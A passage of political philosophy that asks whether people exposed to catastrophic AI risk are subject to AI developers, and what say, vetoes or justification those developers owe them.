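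The claim that exposure is a high degree of subjection is weak for a different reason, which is that it depends on how we measure subjection. We could score each relationship out of ten for how hard it is to escape, how irreversible its effects are, how much is at stake and how far one side directs the other. Exposure to an AI catastrophe might score 10, 10, 10 and 0, while a resident's relation to an income tax law might score 7, 1, 4 and 10. If we average the scores, exposure gets 7.5 and the tax law 5.5, so the exposed are more subject than the taxpayer. But the poisoning of Litvinenko would also score 7.5, and Russia did not govern him. If we multiply the scores instead, exposure gets zero. That is too strict, because someone like the general can have power without yet directing anyone. A person's degree of subjection should rise with how much the other side could use its control to decide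 how she lives. By that measure, the exposed are only slightly subject to AI developers now, but they could become much more so.

The claim about a shared complaint is the most convincing of the three, although the complaint is only partly shared. Only people under an unelected government can object that somebody makes them obey, but they and the people exposed to the risk can both object that others decide whether they will be safe and do not have to answer to them. Someone who agrees with Miller that a vote protects people against domination therefore has a reason to offer the exposed some protection too, even if she denies that they are subjects.

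That protection should give the goatherd a say over the danger, since that is what he has a complaint about. It need not give him an equal vote on everything else a developer does, such as setting the price of a chatbot subscription. He could have his say through a government that helps set limits on the most dangerous work, or through an international body with the power to inspect companies and stop them. A power to stop a training run before it starts would matter more to him than a seat on a board that could only criticise it afterwards, because he may not survive the mistake.

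Giving each person a veto would go too far. If any one of eight billion people could stop the development of superintelligence, a single healthy 20-year-old could impose the harms of waiting on everyone who is dying. Giving each government a veto would have a similar effect on a smaller scale, and a government could withhold its agreement to get something unrelated in return. Giving the power to stop development to a body that answers to many governments avoids some of these problems, but someone would have to decide how many governments must agree, and the complaint of the people exposed to the risk doesn't determine that number.

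The duty to justify has the firmest basis, because developers owe it even to people who are merely affected. They would have to explain why the risk is worth taking, in terms that address both the dying patient who wants them to hurry and the young woman who wants them to wait. A company could not meet this duty just by publishing a low estimate of the risk, because the goatherd could accept the estimate and still ask why the company, rather than someone he can hold to account, had decided that the risk was low enough.
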